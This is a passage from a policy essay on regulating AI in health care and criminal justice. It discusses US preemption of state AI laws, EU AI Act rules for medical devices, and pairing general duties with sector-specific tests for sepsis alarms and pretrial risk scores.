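President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order in December 2025. In it, he criticised Colorado's law by name, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the order could not do so itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding many state rules.

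A single national rule could be simpler for companies and could protect people in states that have no AI law, depending on what it contains. If Congress removed state duties without replacing them, the effect would vary greatly by field. The FDA would still review sepsis alarms, but a job applicant or tenant could lose their only AI-specific protection.

### Why the two fields differ

Health care had a product regulator long before AI. Manufacturers already test devices before sale, outside bodies check the riskier ones, and hospitals report failures. A government can add a few AI tests to this system, so general rules need to contribute enough to justify the extra work. They probably do for deployers' duties and administrative scores, which device law does not cover, but this is less clear for a manufacturer's clinical tests.

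Policing and the courts have mostly had no regulator comparable to those in health care, with exceptions such as the forensic science regulator in England and Wales. Judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence at trial, but in the United States the usual rules of evidence generally do not apply at bail hearings or sentencing, where risk scores matter most. Without general rules, a pretrial risk score would often have no regulator.

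In the EU's dispute, lawmakers could consider moving medical devices out of the AI Act because another law already covered them. No other EU law requires a company to prove that a reoffending score works before a court uses it, so moving these scores out of the AI Act would remove that requirement.

General rules work less well in fields where testing is not routine. The US federal safeguards for high-impact AI are the same for every agency, yet the Department of Veterans Affairs documented them far more fully than the FBI did. Other differences between the agencies may explain some of the gap. But an organisation that already runs clinical studies has the staff and data to assess an algorithm, while a police force may lack both.

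### General duties with sector tests

Governments can combine the two approaches by setting a general duty and letting sector regulators define how to meet it. Suppose the general duty is to check whether a system's errors fall unfairly on one group. A health regulator could require the maker of a sepsis alarm to report missed cases by ethnic group, using blood tests and doctors' diagnoses to confirm who had sepsis. A court regulator could require the maker of a pretrial risk score to report how often it wrongly flags people of each race as high risk. It could also require the maker to test predictions of missed court dates separately from predictions of new arrests, because arrests are a less reliable record of behaviour.

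This would solve much of the problem that Raposo identifies, because nobody would have to create a single standard for both hospitals and courts. The EU has already taken a step towards it. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of particular product laws.

Combining general and sector rules also requires a rule for cases where a sector test is missing. The EU's power to limit duplicate duties handles this well for devices, because the general duty continues to apply unless the Commission finds that device law is equivalent. The proposed reform would instead remove the general duty first and leave patients waiting for a replacement.

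Someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent, and companies will lobby over that decision as they did over Section A. The Commission should publish a comparison of the two duties, including what each requires for different groups of patients, before it grants any exemption. A regulator from outside the field should also be able to object, since specialists may overlook a problem their whole profession shares. For example, American kidney specialists used a race-based formula for about two decades.

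Assessors are another weak point, because combining the device and AI checks saves time only if someone qualified is available to do both. The European Union lets notified bodies that already check devices assess high-risk AI without a separate AI designation for up to 18 months from July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin. Raposo doubts that enough bodies will have the right expertise, and Olbrechts agrees that expertise is uneven.

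In criminal justice, the harder problem is finding someone to write the sector test. Vendors and police have an interest in a test that is easy to pass, and small courts lack statisticians. A state could have a public body write the test, apply it to each risk score once for all the state's courts, publish the score's errors by race, and suspend its use if necessary. Until then, the general duty should apply directly, despite its vague wording, because a defendant can at least ask the court to show how it complied.
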